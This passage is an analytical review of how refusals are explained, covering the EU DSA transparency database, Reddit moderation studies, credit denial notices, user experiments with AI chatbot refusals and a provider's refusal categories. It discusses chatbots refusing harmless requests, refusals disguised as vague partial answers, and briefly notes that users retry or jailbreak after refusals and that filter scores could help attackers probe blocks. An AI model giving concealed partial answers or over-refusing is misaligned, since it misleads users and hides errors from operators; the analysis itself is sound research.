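Article 24(5) requires platforms to send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the Commission. The database excludes the moderated posts and personal data, so researchers can count the stated reasons but can't check whether they are true. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in its first 100 days. All eight met the formal requirements, but most left out optional details, and their entries often conflicted with their own transparency reports.

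Almost every statement relies on the platform's terms. *Automated Transparency* (2024) put the share at over 99.8%, as Ranucci and colleagues report, and the rest rely on legal grounds. A reason based on the terms can still be precise, for example if it identifies a rule against selling prescription medicines. But platforms must choose one of 17 broad categories for each decision, and three of these are catch-alls. Any post that breaks a specific rule also breaks the platform's terms, so the platform can always truthfully choose "other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

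The form's design makes this worse. Ranucci and colleagues found that the official subcategories of this catch-all include nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories. They also had a language model sort 447 policy documents from 31 services into the 17 categories, and 21% of the labels it assigned were the catch-all. The overlap in the official list is stronger evidence than these labels, which often differed from those of the one person who checked a sample. Platforms may be choosing vague categories partly because, on this form, a vague category and a specific one can both be correct for the same decision.

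A vague entry in the database doesn't prove that the user got a vague notice. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) assessed 25 published statements, one per platform, but not the versions that users received. Article 17 requires the user's copy to explain how to appeal, but the public format has no place for this. A platform could also select a precise category in the database and send the user a boilerplate message.

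The entries on automation are hard to trust. Trujillo and colleagues compared 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 with the transparency reports of the same eight platforms. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled none of their statements as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, even though it acted on almost all of the posts the day they appeared. Some of these discrepancies may arise because platforms define "partly automated" differently. But if users get the same labels, many of them are misinformed about whether a person or software judged their post.

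The two sources give different totals for the number of decisions. YouTube reported removing or otherwise restricting users' posts about 30 million times on its own initiative under its terms, but the database contains only about 170,000 of these decisions. For TikTok, the figures are 259 million and 169 million. TikTok received 15.4 million complaints in the same half-year, which is about 6% of the larger number and 9% of the smaller one. Neither percentage is a true appeal rate, because some complaints concern older decisions or come from people whose reports TikTok rejected. Outsiders therefore can't calculate exactly the appeal rate that the worked example puts at 3%.

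Platforms also submit many statements late. The median delay was 18 days for TikTok and 31 days for X, while LinkedIn's entries usually arrived on the day of the decision. These figures measure delays in reporting to the database, not in notifying users. Trujillo and colleagues recommend making more optional fields mandatory, defining automation more clearly and checking files automatically before platforms publish them. These changes would make the records easier to compare, but researchers would still need the posts themselves to judge whether the decisions were right.

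### The Commission's case against Meta

A precise reason is of limited use if the person can't reply to it. In October 2025, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users effectively challenge moderation decisions. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), users could appeal but couldn't explain why they disagreed or supply evidence. Someone who had lost control of a Facebook page, for example, couldn't attach a document proving they owned it. The Santa Clara Principles had called for a chance to add information in 2018.

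Meta has since promised to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. The European Commission made these promises legally binding on 30 November 2026 and gave the company four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta thereby avoided a possible fine, and the Commission never reached a final decision on whether the old appeal forms broke the law.

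Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, reports that the Commission doesn't regard closing this part of the case as a finding that Meta now complies. The commitments don't specify what happens to the evidence. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored has documented more than 700 cases of suspected online censorship across Europe this year, wants Meta to explain who will review the files and how much of the review will be automated. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions.

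The change will make Meta's future figures harder to interpret. If its reversal rate rises in 2027, its moderation may have got worse, or users may be better able to show its mistakes. The rate could also fall if the new form encourages more people with weak cases to appeal.

### Would better reasons change who appeals?

The records don't show whether a better reason would have changed who appealed, which is the most important question for the design of a notice. A clear reason may persuade some people that the platform was right, so they don't appeal. Others who would have given up may appeal because the reason shows them that the platform misread their post. The total number of appeals could then stay the same even if the notice helped both groups.

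In the worked example, 9,000 of the 30,000 appeals succeeded and 21,000 failed. Suppose clearer notices had persuaded half of the people whose appeals failed not to appeal, and had led another 3,000 people whose posts were wrongly removed to do so. There would then be 22,500 appeals, of which 12,000 would succeed. The platform would have made the same removals and corrected a third more errors, but its reversal rate would rise from 30% to 53%, which would look like a sharp decline in the quality of moderation.

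Many other things affect who appeals. A shop that depends on its account for income has more reason to persist than someone whose comment was removed. People may not know about outside dispute bodies, although Article 17 requires platforms to mention them. Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms have made no progress on this. For every outside dispute submitted in the second half of 2025, platforms decided about 3,000 internal complaints. Fear of a penalty could also discourage people, since the DSA lets platforms stop handling complaints from users who often file manifestly unfounded ones. By Maynard's count, YouTube reported doing this about 1.5 million times in the same half-year.

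To separate the effect of the stated reason from all this, researchers would need to know what each notice said, whether its recipient appealed and whether the removal was correct. The public database isn't linked to individual appeals, and the transparency reports contain only totals. Surveys and experiments on how users react to removal notices can partly answer the question, but a platform could test it directly. It could randomly send users either its usual notice or a more specific one, then have independent reviewers check a sample of removals from each group. The better notice would lead more people whose posts were wrongly removed to appeal, without prompting many more appeals from people whose posts had broken the rules.

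## Surveys and field studies of people whose posts or applications were refused

An explanation for a refusal can make the affected person feel that the decision was fair, help them follow the rule next time, or help them get a wrong decision reversed. Researchers have mostly measured the first two effects.

Measures of satisfaction and compliance can miss wrongful refusals. Suppose a platform wrongly removes a painter's nude and sends her a clear, polite notice that cites its rule on nudity. She accepts the decision and posts only landscapes from then on. She would appear satisfied in a survey and compliant in a study of later removals, even though the platform never corrected its mistake. Something similar seems to happen in practice. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes artists who have learned to censor their own work to keep their accounts,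 even though platforms' policies permit nudity in art.

### Asking users about a post they have just lost

Most of the evidence comes from Reddit, a discussion site made up of communities called subreddits. Volunteer moderators in each community set its rules, remove posts and choose whether to explain why.

Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed Reddit users within hours of a removal. They picked subreddits at random, collected recent posts, waited at least three hours and messaged users whose posts moderators had removed. About 8% of those they contacted completed the survey, which left 907 usable responses. Of these users, 60% disagreed that the removal was fair and 24% agreed. In their written comments, 37% didn't understand why their post had been removed, and 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Reddit didn't notify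 users of removals automatically, and 42% of respondents first learned of theirs from the researchers' invitation.

About 40% of respondents had received an explanation. They rated the removal as fairer than the others did and thought themselves more likely to post in the community again, after the researchers adjusted for age, education, gender and past activity on Reddit. The link with fairness was much stronger, with a standardised coefficient of 0.384, or roughly one point on the survey's five-point scale. The coefficient for posting again was 0.088, or roughly a quarter of a point.

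People who learned something new from the explanation rated the removal of their post as fairer, but were no more inclined to post again. Whether the explanation came from a human or a bot, and whether it was a public comment or a private message, made no significant difference.

Users who had read the community's rules before posting were less likely to consider the removal fair. Jhaver and colleagues point out that some rules are subjective or hard to follow, and that some users believed their removed posts had complied. If so, a notice that only repeats the rule may do little for someone who has already tried to follow it.

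The survey can't establish that explanations caused the better ratings. Anyone who got an explanation knew about the removal, while many of the others had just learned of it from the survey. People who had noticed the removal on their own also rated it as fairer, and the main comparison didn't adjust for this. Communities that explain removals may also have clearer rules or friendlier moderators.

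The researchers also did not check whether the removals were correct. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) checked two samples of 48 removed items and found that they had broken the rules. These samples are small and come from a different study, but they suggest that many people who feel wronged may have broken a rule without realising it.

Silence can also lead people to suspect penalties that nobody has imposed. On Reddit, a *shadowban* hides a user's posts from others without telling the user. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023) examines false suspicions of shadowbans, using a survey of 500 users who thought Reddit had shadowbanned them. They had posted to a little-known community where a bot tells people whether they are shadowbanned and which of their recent posts are missing, which Reddit could have told them itself.

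### Whether users break fewer rules afterwards

People whose posts are removed may later act differently from how they first intended. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied later behaviour using a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. They found that explanations often taught users about a community's norms, and users who received them had lower odds of having another post removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from humans. In Georgia Tech's account of the research, Jhaver asks whether it is fair to expect volunteer moderators to take on the extra work of explaining removals. A bot that sends a prepared message for each common violation would spare them much of that work.

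The analysis is observational, because moderators rather than researchers decided who got an explanation. A hypothetical community shows why this matters. It removes 1,000 posts, half from newcomers who misread a rule and half from spammers. Whatever the moderators tell them, 10% of the newcomers and 60% of the spammers will break a rule again. The moderators mostly explain removals to people who look sincere:

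| | Got an explanation | Got none |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 400 | 100 |
| Spammers | 100 | 400 |
| Users who break a rule again | 100 (20%) | 250 (50%) |

The explanations had no effect, yet users who received one were less than half as likely to break a rule again. Statistical adjustment can remove differences that appear in the data, but not a moderator's private guess about which users are worth the trouble of an explanation. The bias could also run the other way if moderators save their explanations for people who keep causing problems.

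Comparing the same people before and after a removal can't by itself show what the removal did, because someone who writes an unusually angry comment will probably be calmer the next day, whether or not a moderator deletes it. In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) separated the effect of deletion from this calming down by studying ChangeMyView, a subreddit for debate. Some users there kept commenting between the time they broke a rule and the time a moderator deleted the offending comment. If a user breaks a rule at noon and loses the comment at six, the comments they write in between follow the violation but not the deletion. The researchers found that deletion reduced rule-breaking in the short term, but found no evidence that it improved users' behaviour in other ways.

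Shan and Qiu (2026), in *Balancing Acts*, followed about 10,000 Reddit users in 40 subreddits through more than 99,000 posts. Alsup reports in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (2026) that users tended to break fewer rules after a removal and to write posts that attracted more upvotes. Both tendencies were stronger when moderators gave an explanation or guidelines. The posts date from before Reddit restricted researchers' access to its data, so they don't describe the site as it is now.

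Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, analysed 11.8 million removals on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Every user in their data received an explanation, so they could compare different senders and wordings, but not users who received an explanation with users who did not. They scored each user's later behaviour for withdrawal (an unusually sharp fall in posting) and resistance (moderators kept acting against an unusually large share of the user's posts). They counted users who showed neither as compliant.

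Users who received a message from a bot complied most. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average compliance score was 0.045 higher than that of users who heard from an individual moderator's account, and 0.078 higher than that of users who heard from an account shared by the moderation team. This was mainly because users were less likely to stop posting after a message from a bot. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an automated message feels less like a personal judgement, while a shared account may leave users feeling they have nobody to appeal to.

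Another possible reason is that bots handle easier cases. About 55% of the bots' explanations concerned account problems, such as an account being too new or having too few points from other users, compared with 15% of individual moderators' explanations. A new user can often solve such a problem by waiting. The bots' advantage held within each type of violation, so the mix of violation types can't account for all of it. But even within one type, moderators may set up bots to catch the clear violations and handle the awkward ones themselves.

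The results on wording are more tentative. Messages that gave more causal reasoning were associated with less resistance, while longer and more elaborate messages were associated with more, especially after harmful or illegal posts. Messages with more logical connecting words were associated with less resistance when the problem was formatting and more when it was the user's account. This would make sense if reasons help most when people can act on them, since a user can reformat a post at once but can't make an account older. However, only 33 of the 480 combinations of wording and circumstances tested remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

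None of these studies can show that a user who avoids further removals has accepted the rule, because the user may have learned to phrase the same insult in a way that moderators miss. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work on explanations left this question open, and their own measure would count such a user as compliant.

Harsher penalties may have different effects. *Social Media Moderation and Content Generation* (2026) found that users of a question-and-answer service wrote more answers after a temporary ban ended, but the quality of their answers fell. Quality improved among users who had earlier received badges or recommendations from the platform.

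### People who see someone else's explanation

When a moderator explains a removal in a public comment, other users can learn from it too. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023) analyzed 85.5 million posts from two large subreddits, r/AskReddit and r/science. They matched users who had witnessed an explanation with similar users who hadn't, and found that the witnesses went on to post more and interact more with others.

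This is evidence that public explanations don't frighten onlookers away, but users who post more aren't necessarily following the rules more closely, though Shan and Qiu report that users seemed to learn from other people's removals. In both studies, users who see more moderation may be more attentive members of the community, and matching can correct for this only as far as the records allow.

In the 2019 survey, users who received a public comment about their removed post rated the removal as no less fair than users who received a private message, even though a public explanation might embarrass them. Moderators can therefore probably explain removals for minor violations in public without making users feel less fairly treated. A lender or bank can't do the same, because its reasons concern someone's private finances.

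### Appeals and the feeling of fairness

If people resent having no say, a chance to appeal should make them feel better about a decision. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested this in a large online experiment. They compared several appeal designs with a version that offered no appeal, and measured whether participants considered an automated moderation decision fair, accountable and trustworthy, and whether they felt in control. The results were:

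- Fairness: no appeal design improved on having no appeal.
- Accountability: no design improved on having no appeal.
- Trustworthiness: no design improved on having no appeal.
- Control: no design improved on having no appeal.

The participants' written appeals may help explain this. They contested the decision, but they also objected to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the system's inconsistency. An appeal form can't settle those broader objections. Participants also defended what they had done and added context, which is the kind of information a reviewer needs to find a mistake. The experiment measured perceptions, so it isn't evidence that appeals fail to correct wrong decisions.

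Other experiments suggest that the outcome influences these feelings more than the procedure does. Pfeuffer's online study of 929 people varied the result of an AI system's decision and how transparent the system was. A favourable result was the strongest predictor of whether people considered the decision fair and trusted the system. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), researchers showed American Facebook users moderation decisions attributed to paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. Users' judgments of legitimacy depended more on whether they agreed with the decision than on who was said to have made it.

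An operator that judges its explanations by customer satisfaction could therefore draw the wrong conclusion, because satisfaction will probably rise if it refuses fewer people, even if its notices are useless. A fairer test would compare different notices among people who received the same refusal. Even then, the most satisfying notice may not be the most useful, since a sympathetic message that leaves out the real reason might score well but give the reader nothing to correct.

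### Getting a mistake corrected

*Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users who had experienced moderation. 230 had appealed and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who hadn't appealed didn't know how, and others didn't expect a reply. Those who had appealed made similar complaints, including missing instructions and no response. Even a clear reason for the removal wouldn't have solved these problems.

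Making appeals easier isn't always better, because moderators have to read them. *AppealMod* (2023) reports a four-month randomised experiment in a subreddit with more than 29 million members. Some users who appealed against a ban went through the usual process, while others first had to answer questions about what had happened. Moderators looked at only about 30% of the appeals in the second group, because the other users gave up, but the number of appeals granted was roughly the same in both groups.

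The extra questions seem to have deterred mainly people whose appeals would have failed anyway. Users were assigned the questions at random, so this is stronger evidence than a comparison of posting histories. But the moderators decided which appeals deserved to succeed, so the experiment can't show how many users in either group had a good case that the moderators failed to recognise. The questions might also be too hard for someone who struggles with the language, though a fluent Reddit user can answer them in five minutes.

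People refused public services may need help from another person. *Contestability on the Margins* recommends that agencies ask applicants whether they want to be connected with an advocate, rather than just printing a phone number. It also suggests that systems could request more information before denying an application. For example, requesting a payslip that an applicant forgot to attach would avoid both the refusal and the appeal.

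Sometimes people know why they were refused, and the problem is the rule or the way software applies it. Facebook once suspended Lance Brown Eyes under a policy that required people to use their real names. Its systems repeatedly flagged the real names of Native Americans as false. According to Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, he had a good idea of what had gone wrong and got his name restored, but his appeal fixed only his own case. Many others also appealed, but Facebook kept using the same systems until the community took the problem to the press.

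Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues held nine workshops on how users affected by moderation could influence it. The 33 participants were artists, people of colour and LGBTQ+ people, groups that moderation had previously harmed. Their proposals centred on better representation, more compassion and better communication, and only the last mainly concerns what a notice contains.

The two sides may also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), researchers asked Arab users for posts that Facebook had deleted around the time of the 2021 unrest between Palestine and Israel, and received 588 responses within two weeks. Arab annotators then judged deleted posts against Facebook's standards, which they interpreted clearly differently from the company. Because participants chose to take part, the study can't be used to estimate how many deletions were wrong. But it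 does show a limit of explanation, since quoting a rule more precisely won't bring a user and a reviewer to the same answer if they interpret it differently.

### Refused credit applicants

Evidence about how applicants use adverse action notices is much weaker. Congress expected people to benefit from knowing why a lender had refused them, and the CFPB has called the notices "a key educational tool". To test that claim, researchers would need to know whether applicants read the notice, understood it, corrected errors or changed their finances, and later got credit. The surveys described here come mainly from industry and don't answer those questions.

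CNN Money (2014) reported on a survey of lenders by VantageScore, a credit-scoring company. Almost half of the lenders thought unclear explanations were frustrating their customers, and only 10% translated their explanations into Spanish. About 38% thought tips on improving a credit score would help, and 33% favoured clearer language. VantageScore was promoting its own website for explaining reason codes, so it had an interest in the finding. Lenders' opinions also don't reliably show what applicants understand.

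PYMNTS's *63% of Cardholders Don't Understand Credit Limit Decisions* reports a more recent survey of 2,199 American cardholders. Most of them didn't clearly understand how card issuers set their limits. A third felt that at least one decision in the past three years had been unfair, as did nearly 60% of borrowers with poor credit. But the survey covered cardholders in general, and about four in ten had received an increase in the past year. Their confusion about credit limits is therefore little evidence of whether a refused applicant understands a letter listing the reasons.

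Credit One Bank's *Denied by a Number* surveyed 1,000 adults who had been denied a financial product or service because of their credit score. The questions covered the type of denial, its financial consequences and how people felt. Such a survey can describe the harm that refusals cause, but it can't show whether a better notice would have reduced it.

Following refused applicants over time would help, but only with a suitable comparison group. Someone may apply for a loan just after an expensive month, when high card balances have lowered their score. If the balances fall over the next few months, the score will probably recover even if the applicant threw the refusal letter away. Srinivasan and colleagues faced the same problem with angry comments.

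A lender could run a better test by randomly choosing which refusal letters include the reasons and which only mention the right to ask for them. It could then compare how many people in each group disputed an error, paid down debt or later qualified for a loan. New applications may be a misleading measure of success, because an applicant who learns that a recent bankruptcy caused the refusal may sensibly wait several years, while one who never learned the reason may apply again the next week and be refused again.

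## Experiments with people refused by AI models

Chatbot researchers have run randomised tests comparing people's reactions to different refusals of the same request. Tests of this kind are missing for credit notices. However, the participants in the chatbot tests rarely need the answer they are refused.

### Brief refusals and informative ones

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of refusal: a brief one with no reason, a factual one, an opinionated one, and one that diverted the user to something else. One of its two studies covered requests beyond the model's technical abilities, and the other, requests that a policy ruled out. Participants found the brief refusal the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

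Later researchers have mostly confirmed that people dislike brief refusals. They have also tested whether the user's motive matters, how a refusal compares with a wrong answer, and what happens when refusals become frequent.

### Five replies to the same question

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, recruited 480 people in the United States and used 20 everyday questions, each with a benign and a malicious motive. For example, a participant asking how vaccines work might play a medical student with an assignment, or someone writing a speech that falsely calls vaccines harmful. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written five replies to each question in advance:

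- *Direct refusal* declines in a few words, without a reason.
- *Refusal with explanation* declines and gives a reason.
- *Redirection* declines and offers related information instead.
- *Partial compliance* gives general information, leaves out the specifics and doesn't mention the omission.
- *Full compliance* answers the question completely.

Each participant rated eight replies: four full answers and one of each kind of refusal. For half of the participants, the chatbot answered the benign requests and refused the malicious ones. For the other half, it did the reverse. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales straight after reading it. Full answers scored about 5.5 for satisfaction, and every kind of refusal did worse:

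| Difference from a full answer | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −3.68 | −2.36 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with explanation | −2.68 | −3.08 | −1.45 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.79 | −1.71 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −1.42 | −0.62 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Explained refusals scored about 1.5 points higher than direct ones for transparency but only 0.8 points higher for satisfaction. The smaller gain in satisfaction makes sense because someone who knows why the chatbot refused still doesn't have the answer. Redirection was about as satisfying as an explanation.

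How ethically appropriate participants found a reply depended far more on the type of reply (22% of the variation) than on the user's motive (0.04%), even though the survey told them to consider the motive. One likely reason is that the questions, such as one about the benefits of a balanced diet, were so ordinary that refusing to answer seems unreasonable whoever is asking. The malicious participants were also only playing a role, and the researchers couldn't check that they stayed in it. The result may not hold for requests that are dangerous in themselves, such as how to make a weapon.

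People with benign motives seem to mind open refusals more than people with malicious motives do, as one would expect, although Zheng and colleagues conclude the opposite from their experiment. Their regression includes a term for whether the chatbot treated the motive correctly. In this design, the motive and the type of reply already determine that, so the regression can't separate the effects. Adding the published coefficients back together gives each group's average. Participants with benign motives were about 0.7 points less satisfied with a direct refusal than those with malicious motives, and 0.6 points less satisfied with an explained one. For partial compliance there was almost no difference.

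### A refusal that looks like an answer

Participants liked partial compliance far more than any other form of refusal, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it. But they define it as "deliberately vague" and say that it creates an "illusion of compliance". Users may believe they have a complete answer when the model has withheld something.

One of the study's benign users wants to recover a relative's deleted messages and family photos. Suppose the model replies that recovery depends on the phone, the backup settings and how much time has passed. This is true, but the user may give up, thinking that nobody can tell them more. They may also keep using the phone, which can overwrite the photos. If the model had said it was leaving out the recovery steps, the user would have known to ask a repair shop.

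A hidden refusal also makes false positives harder to correct. The user has no reason to explain their purpose, rephrase the question or complain, so the operator may never learn that the model is refusing harmless requests. Reddit's shadowbans cause a similar problem, since a user can't contest a restriction they don't know about.

Despite the concealment, participants said the chatbot seemed at least as transparent about what it disclosed when it partially complied as when it refused with an explanation. We can't tell from these ratings whether a reply was honest, because participants saw only the reply and not what the model had left out.

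One argument for vagueness is that people often use it to avoid an awkward refusal, as Zheng and colleagues point out. Another is that an open refusal can show an attacker which requests to reword. But people rely on chatbots for information, and a model can give general information while admitting that it has left out the details. The experiment didn't include a reply like that. The closest was redirection, which moves to a related topic instead of discussing the one the user asked about. It is therefore unclear whether people liked partial compliance for its useful content or because it didn't feel like a refusal. Adding one sentence that admits the omission, and changing nothing else, would separate these two explanations.

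Models currently seldom refuse by partially complying. Zheng and colleagues tested nine models and found this less common than other kinds of refusal. Reward models, which score a model's answers during training, often ranked partial compliance last. The researchers see this as a failure to train models on what users prefer. But the low scores may be desirable if reward models are penalising evasive answers.

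### How models word their refusals

The taxonomy by Li and colleagues classifies a reply by whether the model complied, what reason it gave and how it worded the refusal. Of the refusals by 16 models, 90% were explicit. The other 10% were implicit, a category that includes both expressions of reluctance and replies with no refusal phrase. Hidden refusals therefore seem to be a small minority, at least for the clearly harmful prompts in this study.

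Refusals have also become less apologetic. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4%. Across all the refusals, 55% offered help with something else and 39% provided substantial alternative help.

The reason a model gives for refusing also assigns responsibility. Citing a policy attributes the limit to the provider, while citing ethics, as most refusals do, implies that the user has asked for something wrong. This could feel like an accusation to someone whose harmless request the model has misread. Li and colleagues are particularly concerned about refusals on suicide and self-harm, about 40% of which described the request as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. Expressions of sympathy can also be insulting, for instance when a model responds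 to a violent request by suggesting that the user needs psychiatric help. These risks are plausible, but the study didn't test how users reacted.

### Refusals compared with wrong answers

A model may also refuse because it doesn't know the answer. If it answers anyway, it may produce a *hallucination*, a plausible but false statement. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer refusals or hallucinations. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance, with replies that were correct, deliberately false or refusals.

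The researchers divided participants into five groups. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two each, and two saw four each. In one group of each pair, the refusals came without a reason. In the other, they came with a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

Participants rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones on a five-point scale, but they were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. AI companies train models partly on people's preferences between answers, and Nahar and colleagues warn that this could teach a model to guess when it should answer "I don't know".

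Giving a reason helped only when refusals were rare. With two refusals, it raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91, which is still close to the bottom of the scale. With four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This limits the earlier finding that people prefer informative refusals to brief ones. However, participants who saw four refusals also read each of the two stock reasons twice, so part of the explanation may be that they tired of the repeated wording.

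Giving reasons for a refusal had no significant effect on participants' overall opinion of the system. Participants also rated a system's answers as no more accurate when it sometimes refused.

In this experiment, the researchers assigned the reasons to questions that the same models had answered correctly for other participants, so the reasons did not accurately describe the models' knowledge. A reason can therefore make a refusal more acceptable without being accurate.

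### What users do after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used real conversations with 15 models to study users' behaviour instead of their ratings. Because a model chooses its words partly at random, it may refuse a request from one user and answer a nearly identical request from another. Kireyev compared such cases to estimate how a refusal affects the chance that the user sends another message.

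The study had enough data for precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. In the other six, it had no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and most of the other models are also old.

Users of one model, Koala-13b, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the difference shrank to 3 points when Kireyev compared similar requests. The simple comparison exaggerated the effect of refusals because people who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies.

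For one version of GPT-4, short refusals reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 16.6 percentage points, and long refusals reduced it by 9.6. This fits the finding that people dislike brief refusals, but a long refusal doesn't necessarily give a useful reason. Kireyev measured the effect of refusing and did not try to isolate the effect of the wording.

An operator who measures success by how many people keep chatting after a refusal may be counting users who haven't accepted it. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 41% of the messages sent after a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model try again, and the model often produced the content it had just refused. Of the messages that contained text, 78% repeated or escalated the original request. About 17% used tactics typical of *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, compared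 with about 5% after the model had answered.

### Reasons that contain no information

In a well-known experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library copying machine to let someone else go first. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) summarises the results for a request to copy five pages. When the requester gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. When the reason was being in a rush, 94% agreed. When it was "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed, although everyone at the machine had to make copies.

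Langer called this kind of reason *placebic* because it has the form of an explanation but adds no information. She proposed that people accept an empty reason when the inconvenience is small, and think about its content only when something prompts them to.

Eiband and colleagues tested whether the effect also applies to algorithms. They asked 30 people to plan a diet for their mother with a nutrition app. One group got no explanations, another got real ones, and a third got placebic ones, such as a request for the mother's age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account". On a five-point scale, the median agreement with a statement of trust in the algorithm was 3 with no explanation, 4 with placebic explanations and 5 with real ones.

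The empty reasons may also have changed what people did. The app recommended salad for lunch, although the scenario said that the mother liked it least. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four out of ten people in each of the other groups did. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each group had only ten people, all with a background in IT.

Larger experiments have measured whether people learn anything from an explanation. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical retirees to claim their US state pension. Participants practised on ten cases with placebic explanations, useful ones or none, then tried ten more without help, earning a bonus for accurate choices. Participants found the placebic and useful explanations equally satisfying, but only those given useful ones earned more than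 the group given none.

The same researchers found a similar pattern in chess (*Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, 2025). A placebic explanation for a move was that it was "the most advantageous", while a useful one was that it attacked the king and rook at once. Players found both kinds equally satisfying, but those given useful explanations did better on later puzzles.

Empty reasons, or "placebic explanations", may be less persuasive when people know that they come from software. Shymanski and colleagues describe two such studies. Liu found that placebic explanations increased trust only when people thought a human was involved in the decision. Lee and colleagues found that these explanations made content removals seem less biased when the moderator was human, but not when it was an AI. Removing content is closer to a refusal than diets or chess are, and the result suggests that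 operators can't count on an empty reason to placate users.

It is easy to write an empty reason for a refusal. "We declined your request because it did not pass our checks" is phrased as a reason, but the customer already knew the request hadn't passed. US credit law forbids the equivalent, telling applicants only that they failed to reach the qualifying score.

### When the refusal has consequences

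Most of these experiments measure whether people like or trust a reply in low-stakes tasks. Someone refused a payment or a benefit needs to know whether the stated reason is true, what would resolve the problem, how to object and how long they have. Satisfaction ratings do not measure whether a reply tells them this. Eiband and colleagues did not test high-risk decisions and suggest that others should.

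The pension experiment comes closest to measuring what matters, because participants had to use what they had learned and earned less if they got it wrong. However, the explanations that helped taught them a general strategy, while people who have been refused usually need one specific fact about their own case.

In the earlier example of the blocked bank transfer, a message that named the missing confirmation and ownership check might annoy the customer, but it would tell them what to do next. If the bank blamed a technical fault, the customer might be less annoyed, but might try again later and be blocked again.

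Partial compliance would be even worse. The support agent could reply that transfers to new accounts "can take some time, depending on several factors". That sounds cooperative, and the customer might rate it highly in a survey a minute later. But if the payment was for rent, they might not learn that the bank had blocked it until the landlord asked for the money.

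## Providers' documents: what operators and customers are shown

Researchers wrote or selected the refusals in most of those experiments. In a real product, the AI company decides what a developer learns about a block, and the developer often decides how much to pass on to the customer. Anthropic and OpenAI now give more specific reasons than they did in 2025, in some cases because users discovered undisclosed restrictions.

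### What reaches a developer

Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, a page from the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5, shows that developers used to get no reason for a refusal. The blocked response contained a refusal marker and whatever text the model had already produced, so the developer had to write a message for the customer without knowing why the response was blocked.

Newer Claude models add the policy category and one-sentence explanation mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories, and warns that harmless work can trigger at least four of them:

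| Category | What it covers | Charge if blocked before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware, exploits and other cyber harm | No |
| bio | Dangerous lab methods and other biological harm | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Developing competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Getting the model to write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | Other parts of the usage policy | No |

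Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to discourage people from probing its filters on a large scale. It charges only in categories where it measures few false positives, which suggests that it is less sure of its cyber blocks. A developer whose harmless biology question is wrongly blocked is still charged for the request.

The explanation adds little to the category. Anthropic's example is "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm", and a sample from AWS, which also sells access to Claude, similarly refers to restrictions on "violative cyber content". When a refusal fits no category, the category and explanation fields are both empty. Anthropic describes this as normal and permanent, so some developers will keep getting refusals with no reason given.

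The response has no field for the words that triggered the filter, the text of the rule or a confidence score. Suppose a company that teaches computer security finds that the filter blocks 50 of its 1,000 daily requests. With scores, it could see whether these were borderline cases that a small change to its exercises might fix. But scores would also help an attacker. If deleting one word lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.81, the attacker would know to keep making similar changes, whereas a plain refusal shows only that the new wording was blocked too.

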